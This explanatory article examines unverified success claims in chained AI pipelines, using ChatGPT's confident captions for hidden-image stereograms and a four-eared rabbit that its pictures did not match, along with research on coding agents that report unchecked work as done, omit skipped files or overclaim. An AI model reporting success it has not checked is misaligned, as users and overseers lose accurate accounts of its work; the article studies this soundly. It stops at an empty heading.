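# Unverified success claims in chained AI pipelines

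## How a language model and an image generator divide the work

In a chained AI pipeline, the output of one model or program is the input of the next. Each model or program is a component, and the point where one component passes on its output is a hand-off. When a user asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, for a picture, for example, a language model writes instructions for a separate image generator and then writes the reply that appears with the picture. The language model is the coordinating model. Its reply usually contains a success claim, a statement that the system has achieved the requested result. The claim is unverified if the coordinating model makes it without evidence from the picture itself, even if the picture happens to be right.

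In April 2024, Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked ChatGPT for a "magic eye" image of a dolphin, as she describes in *Hidden 3D Pictures*. These images, also called autostereograms, were popular in the 1990s. They look like noisy repeating patterns until the viewer defocuses their eyes and a three-dimensional shape appears. ChatGPT then used DALL-E 3 to generate images, and the picture it returned had psychedelic colours, repeated patterns and a dolphin in full view. According to the caption, Shane should have been able to see a hidden dolphin if she relaxed her vision and looked through the image.

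### The parts of the pipeline

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then continues whatever text it receives, a word or part of a word at a time. The material it works from is called its context, which normally includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, the developer's instructions and any results from other programs. Some models also accept images. Anything outside the context can affect the output only through what the model learned in training.

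An image generator is a model that produces an image from a written description and, in newer versions, from other images as well. A language model that writes only text cannot draw, but it can write a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a program and supplies its input. Software around the model recognises the message, runs the program and adds something to the model's context. The developer chooses what to add, which may be the whole result, part of it, or only a notice that the program has finished.

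Shane compares the arrangement to apps on a phone. The text app can launch the image app, but they are different programs, and having an image app on the same phone does not make the text app better at judging pictures.

### One request from start to finish

Shane repeated the test with a unicorn, and for that request she published the text that passed between the two models. The request went through five steps.

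1. The user's words. Shane asked, in eleven words, for a magic eye 3D stereo image of a unicorn. Her request entered the language model's context.
2. The rewritten prompt. The language model did not forward those words. It wrote about 110 words of its own for DALL-E 3, describing a stereogram that "reveals a hidden image of a unicorn when viewed correctly", with a magical forest, complex patterns and an illusion of depth. A text that the coordinating model sends to the image generator in place of the user's words is a rewritten prompt.
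3. The image. DALL-E 3 produced a unicorn, plainly visible in the centre. Multicoloured patterns covered the whole picture, but they did not repeat and created no stereo effect.
4. The return. The picture appeared in Shane's chat window. By her account ChatGPT applied no image recognition to it, so that whatever DALL-E 3 had done was "a big blank" to the language model.
5. The reply. The language model wrote that it had created a stereogram with a unicorn hidden in its intricate patterns, and advised her to give her eyes time to adjust.

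On this account, the information about the picture was lost at the fourth step, when the image was returned to the user but not to the language model. When the model wrote its caption, its context held the user's request, its own 110-word prompt and at most a notice that the tool call had finished, none of which described the image actually produced.

The caption's wording fits that explanation well. Both the rewritten prompt and the caption contain the word "intricate", a reference to the viewer's eyes adjusting, and encouragement to look for the unicorn. Almost every phrase in the caption has a counterpart in the prompt, and none depends on what DALL-E 3 drew.

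In a third example, Shane asked for a sea turtle with no hint of the animal visible until the viewer defocused correctly. She got an extremely obvious turtle, starkly outlined against a plain background, which is further from a stereogram than the unicorn was. The caption called it "highly challenging". The caption's claim had become stronger along with the request, even though the picture was, if anything, worse. A caption based on the picture would have made a weaker claim.

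Shane inferred from ChatGPT's behaviour that it never received the picture, but a model that received the picture and ignored it could have written the same three captions. This is a real possibility, since in the same post ChatGPT misread lettering that it had drawn in text characters, even though the full drawing was in its context. Google's Gemini, which then used a separate generator named Imagen 2, made similar claims about a plainly visible dove. Three pictures and a handful of follow-ups are too few to estimate a failure rate for either product, but they show how such a claim arises.

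A smaller loss also occurred when the language model rewrote the request for the image generator. The main requirement was that the unicorn be hidden. The rewritten prompt mentions this several times, but it describes the effect on a viewer and never specifies the repeating pattern that produces it. It also asks for a horn and mane "clearly discernable amidst the pattern", so an image generator that drew an obvious horn was following at least that part of its instructions.

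### Why the coordinating model rewrites the prompt

OpenAI kept the prompt-rewriting step after DALL-E 3. In its developer guide to the image generation tool, OpenAI states that the mainline model, its term for the general language model in charge of the conversation, "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". OpenAI gives no other reason there, but the purpose is fairly easy to infer from its other material.

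People write short requests. *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's lesson for users, advises that one to three clear sentences are usually enough. A finished picture contains far more detail than three sentences can specify about layout, lighting, background and style, so some component has to supply the rest. A language model can write out the missing details before any drawing starts, which leaves a record that a developer can read.

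The language model can also supply context from the conversation. In one of the sample exchanges in OpenAI's *Image generation*, the general guide for developers, the user requests an image of a cat hugging an otter and then writes "Now make it look realistic". An image generator given only those five words would have no subject to draw. The language model has the earlier messages in its context and can turn the instruction into a complete one.

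Safety is another reason to rewrite a request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, the thinking mode for images introduced in April 2026 is trained to turn requests for forbidden pictures into requests for acceptable ones. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader found violations in 22.0% of the resulting images in standard mode and 6.7% in thinking mode, and OpenAI attributes the difference to this training. When the system departs from a request on purpose, a reply that presented the picture as exactly what the user had asked for would be wrong, however well the generator had drawn it.

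Every rewrite of a prompt involves choices that the user did not make. In the cat and otter example, the sample request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it slightly unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt that OpenAI prints puts the scarf on the otter and makes both animals cute and friendly, "in a warm, heartwarming style". Most users would probably be content with that, but a user who wanted the scarf on the cat would get a picture that matched the revised prompt and not what they had asked for.

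Developers can see the change because the record of the tool call includes the revised prompt. The sample record also includes the image and a status field with the value "completed", but no assessment of the image. The status describes only the call, so a coordinating model would be wrong to treat it as evidence about the scarf.

### The design in 2026

DALL-E 3 is no longer in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May, and OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* confirms that the company has withdrawn the official DALL·E version of the assistant. The work is still divided between a language model and an image generator. A developer who wants pictures inside a conversation names two models in one request, for instance GPT-6 Astra as the mainline model and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst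 as the image model.

A developer's program can also call the image model directly through OpenAI's Image API (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). OpenAI recommends this route for generating a single image from a single prompt. It returns an image without commentary. The success claim arises only in the conversational route, where a language model sits between the image model and the user and writes a reply.

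The main change since Shane's test is that images can now go back to the language model. OpenAI's conversational route, the Responses API, "accepts image inputs and outputs within context". A developer can put an earlier image back into the conversation, refer to it by an identification number, or continue from a previous response, and the system can then edit the picture instead of starting again. The fourth step in the unicorn request therefore no longer has to be missing.

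The coordinating model can check an image only if the image is returned to it, but returning the image does not ensure that the model checks it. OpenAI presents the return of images as a way to edit over several turns, with the user looking at the picture, finding a fault and asking for a correction. OpenAI has said much less publicly about whether the coordinating model examines a new image before writing the sentence that accompanies it.

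### What OpenAI documents about checking, and what the press reports

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its thinking mode on 21 April 2026. In the launch post, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026), OpenAI calls the model "our first image model with thinking capabilities". In the system card of the same day, OpenAI explains that the mode adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, so the system can search the web, make several images from one prompt and turn a basic prompt into a "thought-through final image". In its *ChatGPT release notes* for that date, OpenAI writes that with more time to think, the model "can plan and refine image outputs before generating them". Taken literally, this means the planning and refining end before there is a finished picture to inspect.

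Several outlets made the stronger claim that ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks its own output. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) lists the ability to "double-check its output" as new. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* uses nearly the same phrase for the thinking and pro models. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* says the system verifies its own work, and The Next Web lists "output verification" as a feature of thinking mode. The phrases are so alike that they very probably come from one OpenAI announcement, so they should count as a single claim by the developer about its own product rather than as four independent confirmations.

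The claim may well be true. OpenAI's launch post says that a set of up to eight images can "sequentially build on one another" while characters and objects stay the same, which suggests that some component has access to the earlier images. But the reported phrases don't specify what the double-check involves. The system might compare the picture with the user's words or with the rewritten prompt, and for Shane's unicorn these comparisons would have given different results about the horn. It might check every element of the request or only the spelling of text in the picture. If it finds a fault, it might redraw the picture, mention the fault in the reply, or do neither. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declined to disclose the model's architecture.

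The system card describes a monitor, a separate model that can read both text and pictures, which inspects each final image before the user sees it and blocks any that break OpenAI's content policies. In the test with deliberately provocative prompts, the monitor caught 598 of the 685 violating images in standard mode (87.3%) and 357 of 464 in thinking mode (76.9%). It checks whether the picture is allowed, so a permitted picture of a clearly visible unicorn would pass. OpenAI describes no step that compares the picture with the request, but this is only weak evidence that no such step exists, since a safety report is not the first place one would expect to find a quality check.

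ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports total use of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the company's image models for developers. It lists sharper detail, faster generation, more precise editing and better consistency across successive edits as improvements. The list does not include checking the result against the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* again describes a final policy check on the generated image, built on the same safety stack.

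The reported double-check, even if it works as the phrase suggests, applies only to the thinking mode. The help page lists that mode for the Plus, Pro and Business subscriptions, with the Enterprise and Edu plans to follow. Everyone else uses the standard mode, and neither OpenAI's pages nor the press reports mention any check of the picture against the request in that mode.

Better image generators make false success claims rarer because their images match the request more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* tested a prompt that required a horse to ride an astronaut and in no circumstances the reverse, and both modes handled it well. That single prompt tests the drawing, and the accompanying reply could have rested on as little evidence as in 2024 and still been correct. According to PetaPixel, OpenAI acknowledges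 remaining weaknesses in precise physical reasoning and fine structural accuracy, and notes that highly detailed diagrams may need additional review. An autostereogram seems likely to be difficult too, since it depends on exact spacing across the whole image.

According to a journalist at The Decoder, Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana Pro can both "think" before generating an image. This comparison covers only the preparation before drawing, so it doesn't establish whether Google's system examines the image afterwards.

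Pipelines with the same structure are also used outside image generation. A coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software, calls a test program and then tells the user whether the tests passed. Since an update on 14 May 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have been able to view the test results themselves from a phone. A main agent can also give part of a job to a subagent, a second model with its own context, and report on that work from whatever the subagent sends back.

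## What an unverified success claim is

A success claim is unverified if the system had no evidence from the result itself when it made the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose a user asks for a drawing of a rabbit with four ears. An image generator produces a picture, and the coordinating model writes, "Here is the drawing of a rabbit with four ears." The model could write this sentence in four different situations.

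| | The coordinating model had evidence from the picture | The coordinating model had no evidence from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **The rabbit has four ears** | The picture went back to the model, and the caption agrees with it. The claim is true and has support. | The model wrote the caption from its prompt, and the generator happened to draw four ears. The claim is true by luck, and unverified. |
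| **The rabbit has two ears** | The picture went back to the model, which miscounted the ears or disregarded them. The claim is false despite the evidence. | The model wrote the caption from its prompt, and the generator drew an ordinary rabbit. The claim is false, and unverified. |

The coordinating model has evidence from the result if its context contains information about this particular picture. That could be the picture itself or a description from another program that had inspected it. A notice that the tool call had finished would not count, because it would be the same for any picture.

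The true but unverified caption matches the picture by luck, even if the generator is very good at drawing rabbits, because the model would have written the same words over a rabbit with two ears. A user therefore can't tell from the caption whether the picture is right.

### Related terms

A false success is a success claim about a task that has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applies the term to agents, which are language models that act through tools. The agent says in its final message that it completed an action, such as issuing a refund, but the tool record and the test's score indicate that it did not. In an honest failure, the agent acknowledges that it could not do what the user wanted. Unlike a false success, which is untrue whatever evidence the agent had, an unverified success claim can be true.

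*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider term, "unfaithful reporting", for false or unsupported claims by coding agents about their own actions and results. It separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and notes that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code, and filtered out almost everything except a summary line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary can appear alongside error messages. The agent had evidence that the check had run, but no evidence of its result, much like a coordinating model whose context shows only that an image call has finished.

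*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying the definition requires no judgement about the agent's intent or whether the finished work is correct. If a coordinating model that never received the picture wrote "I checked the picture, and the rabbit has four ears", the part about checking would be an overclaim and the part about the ears would be an unverified success claim, even if the picture did show a rabbit with four ears.

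Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and to report how they had scoped the review. They also have a category, *omission*, for agents that skipped files and neither disclosed this nor explicitly claimed a full review. The equivalent in the image case is a reply that delivers the rabbit without mentioning that the ears have not been checked.

"Hallucination" is not an exact term for an unverified success claim. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the material in the model's context, from extrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with external, verifiable information. If the picture never returned to the model, the rabbit caption is not an intrinsic hallucination, because it repeats the prompt and agrees with everything else in the context. It would be an extrinsic hallucination if the picture showed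 a two-eared rabbit, and not a hallucination if the picture showed a four-eared one.

In one of their examples, an agent tried to switch from a chat with one colleague, Mike, to a chat with another, Mark. The switch failed, but the agent acted as if it had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The screen showed the agent that it was still in Mike's chat, so it had evidence of the failure and acted against it.

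A lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false. A coordinating model without feedback has nothing in its context to indicate that the picture is wrong, so in the basic case its claim of success is not a lie. Whether some systems conceal failures on purpose is a separate question.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted lying with what he called bullshit. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while bullshit need not be false but misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the term to language models, arguing that these programs cannot be concerned with truth and are designed to produce text that merely looks like a statement of fact.

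Frankfurt's notion of bullshit is probably the closest of these to an unverified success claim, because it also covers true statements. But Hicks and colleagues apply it to everything a language model does. On their view, a caption would be bullshit even if the model had received the picture and counted the ears correctly, so the term doesn't distinguish captions written with the picture from captions written without it. Someone who cares about truth can also make an unverified claim. For example, a shop assistant might sincerely assure a customer that a sealed box contains the blue cup without having looked inside.

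### Davis's image experiments

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested ChatGPT-4o in November 2024 with 17 requests for pictures of things with unusual parts or labels. He published the full exchanges in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024). ChatGPT had up to three attempts at each request, and Davis usually described the fault after a wrong picture.

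One request was for a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT described its picture as a cute rabbit with four ears, but the rabbit had two. When Davis pointed this out, ChatGPT replied with a rabbit "now with four long ears as requested", which again had two. In its third reply, ChatGPT wrote that the rabbit "now clearly has four distinct ears". It still had two, though Davis noticed that the ears grew larger each time.

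He also asked for a violin with strings but no bridge, the small wooden piece that holds the strings away from the body. All three pictures were almost identical and showed a bridge. The second and third replies nevertheless stated that the bridge was gone and that the strings lay flat against the body.

These replies are clearly false successes, which an outsider can confirm by comparing the captions with the pictures. It is harder to establish whether they are also unverified, because that depends on what evidence the system had for each caption. Davis's record contains the words and the pictures but not the data passed between the components, which an outsider would need to find that evidence.

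The wording suggests that the captions came from the prompts. When Davis explained that a bicycle's front wheel belongs below the handlebars, the next reply described a front wheel as "correctly positioned below the handlebars". Strings would lie flat on a violin without a bridge, so the text correctly describes the request but not the picture. Marcus (2024), in a post about the same test that he wrote with Davis, similarly observes that the text about the rabbit and the violin correctly reflects the prompt, but the image generator cannot turn it into a correct picture.

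From the second attempt onwards, the coordinating model had some relevant evidence, since Davis had told it that the previous picture was wrong, but it had no feedback on the new one. If anything, Davis's feedback was a reason for caution, yet by the third attempt the caption had become more emphatic.

ChatGPT captioned some correct pictures in much the same way as the failures. Two of these were a two-headed deer and a table with a glass top and wooden legs, which Davis marked as correct at the first attempt. If the model had no access to the pictures, these captions were right by luck.

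In a few cases, even the truth of the claim is debatable. Davis asked for a cat with human hands instead of paws and got a picture of a cat with a human behind it. He called this arguably correct because "with" is ambiguous. His third picture of a gold airplane with purple wings was correct only if the stabilisers at the back count as wings.

In one case, ChatGPT did not claim success. After two failed attempts to use purple to colour the parts of a person that hold things, it replied that it had encountered issues, that the tool had not been able to process the image correctly, and that it could try again. Davis gave ChatGPT credit for this honest failure, and added that one of its major failings is not recognising when it is in trouble. But the reply described only a problem with the tool, so the coordinating model may have been passing on an error message, which it could do without recognising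 anything about a picture.

Davis (2025) repeated the 17 requests in July 2025 and reported the results under the same title. Four requests still failed after three attempts, down from 11 in the earlier test. The joint post with Marcus gives 13 failures for the earlier test, and borderline pictures such as the airplane may explain the difference. The improvement is large on either count. The rabbit now had four ears and the violin had no bridge, both at the first attempt. Davis also noticed that ChatGPT, which had "invariably" described each image in November 2024, now added only a minimal text.

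### Pictures without a description

Showing a picture without a description is some improvement, because no false reassurance can make the user doubt what they see. The user can check a detail such as a rabbit's ears at a glance.

Leaving out a success claim does not mean the output was checked. In the July 2025 test, Davis asked ChatGPT for a picture of a coffee cup with many holes, and objected twice that the result was physically impossible. ChatGPT agreed and offered a version in which a solid inner liner would hold the coffee. Davis accepted, but the new picture showed no liner, and Davis records no text that pointed this out. After such a specific offer, a user would reasonably expect the picture to include the liner.

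The silent delivery is probably not an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* describe a test that Peter Pagin suggested for indirect assertions such as irony. The test replaces the explicit sentence in an argument with the indirect expression and asks whether the argument still seems valid. "If the cup has a liner, it will hold coffee. The cup has a liner. So it will hold coffee" is a valid argument. If someone hands over a picture instead of saying the middle sentence, the argument is missing a premise. Pagin's test is for sentences, so applying it to an act stretches it somewhat, but the result supports the view that silence removes the claim.

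A report that doesn't mention skipped work still leaves the user uninformed, and the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues show how many such reports a count of explicit false claims can miss. Grok-4.6 left at least one file untouched in 82 of its 100 reviews. It falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of those 82, the lowest share of the twelve models, but didn't mention the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made an explicit false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 looks far more honest if only explicit claims are counted, but when omissions are included, it gave a misleading account in 76% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.

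Those agents were told to report the scope of their review, so any that left it out did not do everything they were asked. Someone who asks for a picture usually hasn't asked whether it will be checked, so not mentioning checks is a smaller fault. It becomes more serious when the user can't easily inspect the result, as with the hidden dolphin in an autostereogram.

### The argument from norms of assertion

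An assertion, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007), is a speech act in which something is claimed to hold. Many philosophers think that a norm governs assertion, meaning a rule about what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Their work suggests an argument that an unverified success claim is faulty even when it is true:

1. To assert something is to present oneself as having adequate grounds for it.
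2. The coordinating model had no grounds from the picture.
3. Its claim therefore gives a misleading impression of its grounds, whatever the picture shows.

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the reader of a caption would expect the grounds for it to come from the picture. This seems plausible for a sentence about what a picture contains, but some of the objections below give reasons to doubt it.

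Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* defends a stronger version of the opening premise, that speakers present themselves as knowing what they assert. He points out that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to an assertion, even when the speaker has not mentioned knowledge. "It is raining but I do not know it is" sounds wrong, although both halves could be true at once. Speakers who are less sure add a hedge such as "I think" or "reportedly". In the case of the rabbit caption, "The rabbit has four ears, but I do not know how many ears it has" sounds just as odd. A coordinating model without the picture could answer "How do you know?" only by referring to its own instructions.

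Benton concludes that one should assert only what one knows. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, rejects this rule but is willing to grant that speakers present themselves as knowing. They could do so for reasons other than the rule. He describes a theory from the philosopher Peter van Elswyk that the grammar of a plain statement contains an unspoken "I know". Graham also finds some force in a weaker reading of "How do you know?" as a request for reasons, since people stop asking once they have heard good ones. All of these views are compatible with the premise about grounds.

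Part of the dispute concerns a story about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a particular Rolex. The inventory lists it, but this time it is wrong. John Turri asked participants whether Maria should tell the guest that she has the watch, and more than 80% answered no, which suggests a norm that assertions must be true. In *No Knowledge Required*, Reuter and Brössel (2018) asked instead whether the assertion was permissible, and according to Graham, nearly 77% judged that it was. Graham thinks the word "should" led Turri's participants to consider Maria's aim of telling the truth rather than the rule she had to follow. Turri (2021), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, replies that the justification people require for an assertion is itself sensitive to truth.

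Maria consults her inventory in every version, so the experiments are about a well-grounded claim that turns out to be false. The lucky caption is true but has no such grounds, so people's tolerance of Maria's mistake does not justify the caption.

The lucky caption violates most of the proposed norms. It fails the knowledge norm, and also a norm of justified belief unless the model had some other good ground. The clearest exception is the philosopher Matthew Weiner's truth norm, as summarised by Benton. Its main rule permits any true assertion, although a secondary rule requires evidence. A norm that requires only sincere belief would also permit a groundless claim, but it is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they have beliefs.

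Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, proposes that a speaker should assert something only if they are in a position to know it. This norm avoids the difficulty because it separates assertion from belief. A coordinating model that has received the picture may be in a position to know, but one that has received only a completion notice is not. This distinction is very close to the one between the table's two columns.

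The argument's opening premise is only about the impression a statement gives, so it can hold despite much of the disagreement about these norms. Relying on one norm would make the argument fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes strong disagreement about which norm governs assertion, and it discusses Herman Cappelen, who denies that assertion exists as a distinct type of speech act.

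It is also uncertain whether language models can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and those who interact with it can sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, place chatbots in an intermediate category of "proto-assertors". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the term "quasi-assertion" and the suggestion that people might gain knowledge from such output if an earlier information state reliably causes it. A caption written without the picture fails even this modest condition, because no state of the model carried information about this rabbit's ears. The caption could mislead a reader about the ears whether or not it is an assertion in the full sense.

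### Objections and replies

A caption such as "Here is the drawing of a rabbit with four ears" can reasonably be read as only identifying what was requested, just as a waiter who says "Here is your mushroom soup" has not tasted the soup. This reading fits many of the first captions in Davis's test, which repeat the request and invite adjustments. It is much less convincing for the later ones. After Davis had written that the rabbit still had two ears, the statement that it now clearly had four was about the one point in dispute.

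The invitations to comment do not solve the problem either. With "Let me know if this matches what you had in mind", the agent invites the user to say whether they are satisfied, but its claim about the ears remains just as firm. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent had tested a software plugin only with a stand-in for the real service. The agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and asked the user to try again, but the plugin hung as soon as the user did. They accept that this wording preserved some uncertainty, but conclude that the agent's final assurance was stronger than the test justified.

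Users can check an image themselves, since anyone can count the ears on a rabbit. This reduces the harm of a false caption, which may mislead nobody. But the coordinating model still has no grounds for claiming success, and the user may need several more rounds of correction, as Davis did. Users are also less likely to check work other than images. Yang and colleagues point out that developers often accept an agent's work after reading only its report, and that an agent that takes over the job later has no other description of what happened.

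The most difficult objection is that if a tool has nearly always worked, its record may be enough for the coordinating model to report that it has worked again. Philosophers have often answered this kind of argument with the example of a lottery. Many think people shouldn't state flatly that a ticket will lose until they have heard the result, however long the odds, because the odds don't amount to knowledge. But Benton acknowledges that not everyone shares this judgement, and both he and Graham give it little weight.

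Some reliance on past behaviour is clearly acceptable. Yang and colleagues examined an agent's report that the command npm install had created a file named package-lock.json. The file had been absent beforehand and the installation had succeeded, but the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The study's annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The claim was unverified, but there seems to be little wrong with it. An unverified claim can therefore have adequate support from other evidence, and the argument from norms establishes a fault only when that support is too weak for how confidently the claim is stated.

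The other support for the captions was weak when the pictures were unusual. In November 2024 ChatGPT failed on most of Davis's requests even after three attempts, so its past record was a reason to doubt the captions. By the third rabbit, it had also failed twice in the same conversation. In July 2025 Davis marked ten of the 17 pictures as correct on the first attempt. A record like that might justify saying "this is probably what you asked for", but not stating outright that the rabbit has four ears.

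## What a system can say about a result it has not seen

A coordinating model that receives nothing back from the image generator can still write a true caption, but the caption can't depend on whether this particular picture came out right. A short argument from probability theory shows why, and its premises show which changes to a pipeline would remove the limit.

### The independence argument

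Let U be the user's request, P the rewritten prompt, Y the image and R the report that the user reads with it. The argument has two premises:

1. The image generator draws Y from P, with some random variation.
2. The coordinating model writes R from U and P alone, with random variation that is unrelated to the generator's.

It follows that R and Y are independent once U and P are fixed:

Pr(R | U, P, Y) = Pr(R | U, P)

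The left side is the probability of a particular report given the request, the prompt and the picture. The right side leaves out the picture, and the probability stays the same. The report "Here is the drawing of a rabbit with four ears" is therefore equally likely whether the generator drew four ears or two from the same prompt. Someone who already has the request and the prompt learns nothing about the picture from the report.

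The same prompt can produce both good and bad pictures. Many image generators start from random noise, which depends on a number called the seed. *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator, was asked for pictures of two objects against various backgrounds. With one seed, 14 of 16 pictures were correct, and with another only 3 were. A coordinating model that had neither the seeds nor the pictures would have had no reason to caption the two sets differently.

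Most unverified claims can still be true. If a generator draws four-eared rabbits correctly 99% of the time, 99% of the captions that claim four ears will be true. An unverified report can also be useful to the user, who usually hasn't read the rewritten prompt. If a caption describes an otter in an orange scarf, a user who wanted the scarf on the cat can infer that the prompt was wrong and that the picture probably is too. The caption is independent of the picture only among pictures made from the same request and prompt.

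### When the premises fail

The second premise fails if the coordinating model receives anything that depends on the new picture before it writes its report, such as the picture itself, a description of it or an error message. A user's complaint about the previous picture may make the next report more cautious, but the report will be equally cautious whatever the new picture shows. The argument therefore still applies if U and P are replaced by everything in the model's context.

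The premise about random variation can also fail. If the software passed the generator's seed to the coordinating model, and the model also had a record of how well each seed performed, its report could be more confident for the better seeds, even without the picture. The benefit would probably be modest. When Li and colleagues compared five seeds on requests for four objects, accuracy ranged from 28.3% to 41.0%.

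A more important exception is a single model that produces both the text and the image. If it writes the report after the image and still has access to the image or the internal state that produced it, R can depend on Y. If it writes the text first, Y can depend on R instead, because the model can draw the image to match the text. The report can be inaccurate in either case, since the internal state may contain more information about the intended image than about the finished one. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of ChatGPT Images 2.0, so outsiders can't tell from its design whether the premises hold for it.

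A program that discards faulty pictures before delivery makes every success claim more likely to be true, including claims by a coordinating model that receives no picture. But that model's caption still does not depend on which of the remaining pictures is delivered.

An outsider with enough access could test whether the report depends on the picture by substituting a different picture, keeping the request and prompt fixed, and checking whether the report changes. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar test for models that answer questions about images. If a model's answers have much the same distribution with and without the image, it is not basing them on the image.

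Asadi and colleagues also show that a detailed or correct answer is poor evidence that a model received a picture. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because the wording and structure of the questions contained so many clues to the answers.

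*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that a model without the image fills in the one its training makes most likely for the question, then answers about that image. In its account, training does little to discourage this, because no training example is missing its image and a model that ignores images can score nearly as well as one that uses them. For a coordinating model, the image that best fits the prompt is one in which the generator followed every instruction. This would explain why Shane's captions described a hidden unicorn, though the paper's experiments concern questions about images, not captions for newly generated ones.

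### Predicting which requests are hard

A language model may be able to tell that some requests are harder than others. The independence argument allows for this, because R can depend on U and P in any way. A system could use a request's apparent difficulty to claim success only when success is likely.

Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and the generator gets 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. One system claims success every time. Another sorts the requests perfectly, claims success on the easy ones and warns the user about the hard ones. The results for 1,000 requests are as follows.

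| | Claims success every time | Claims success on easy requests, warns on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Success claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| Claims that are true | 575 (57.5%) | 475 (95%) |
| False successes | 425 | 25 |
| Warnings attached to a correct picture | 0 | 100 |

The second system has received no more pictures than the first, yet its claims are far more reliable. The objection therefore refutes the view that a system without feedback can only guess. But the second system still claims success for 25 wrong pictures and issues 100 unnecessary warnings, and it cannot identify these errors without information from the pictures.

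Research on image generators supports the assumption that difficulty can be partly judged from the request. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number of objects 75.0% of the time when asked for two, 29.2% for four and 16.7% for six. *FineGRAIN* (2025) reports a similar decline for lettering, with success rates of 52.0% for text of three tokens (words or parts of words), 13.6% for ten and zero by fifty. In *PQPP* (2024), Poesina, Costache and colleagues collected human judgements of how well generators handled different prompts, and tested programs that predict a prompt's difficulty before an image is generated.

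A general predictor is harder to build. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) finds that a prompt's difficulty depends on how many concepts it contains rather than how sophisticated its vocabulary is, but leaves to future work a predictive measure that applies across benchmarks. Difficulty also changes over time, as it did for the four-eared rabbit between Davis's two tests, so a coordinating model trained before the current generator existed could warn about the wrong requests.

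Language models are also not very good at predicting their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Before work began, a second copy of each model read the task and the existing code, and estimated the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

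An overconfident model could still be useful if it gave higher estimates to the tasks that later succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored 0.53, 0.62 and 0.64, with wide margins of error.

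In the example above, a system that sorted requests perfectly into easy and hard would score 0.88. One that put 70% of each kind in the right group would score 0.65, about the same as the best of the three models, and 72.5% of its success claims would be true. The comparison is rough because predicting whether a computer program will succeed is a different task from predicting whether a picture will. Still, it suggests that, with current abilities, sorting requests would bring much less improvement than the table shows.

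### Open and closed loops

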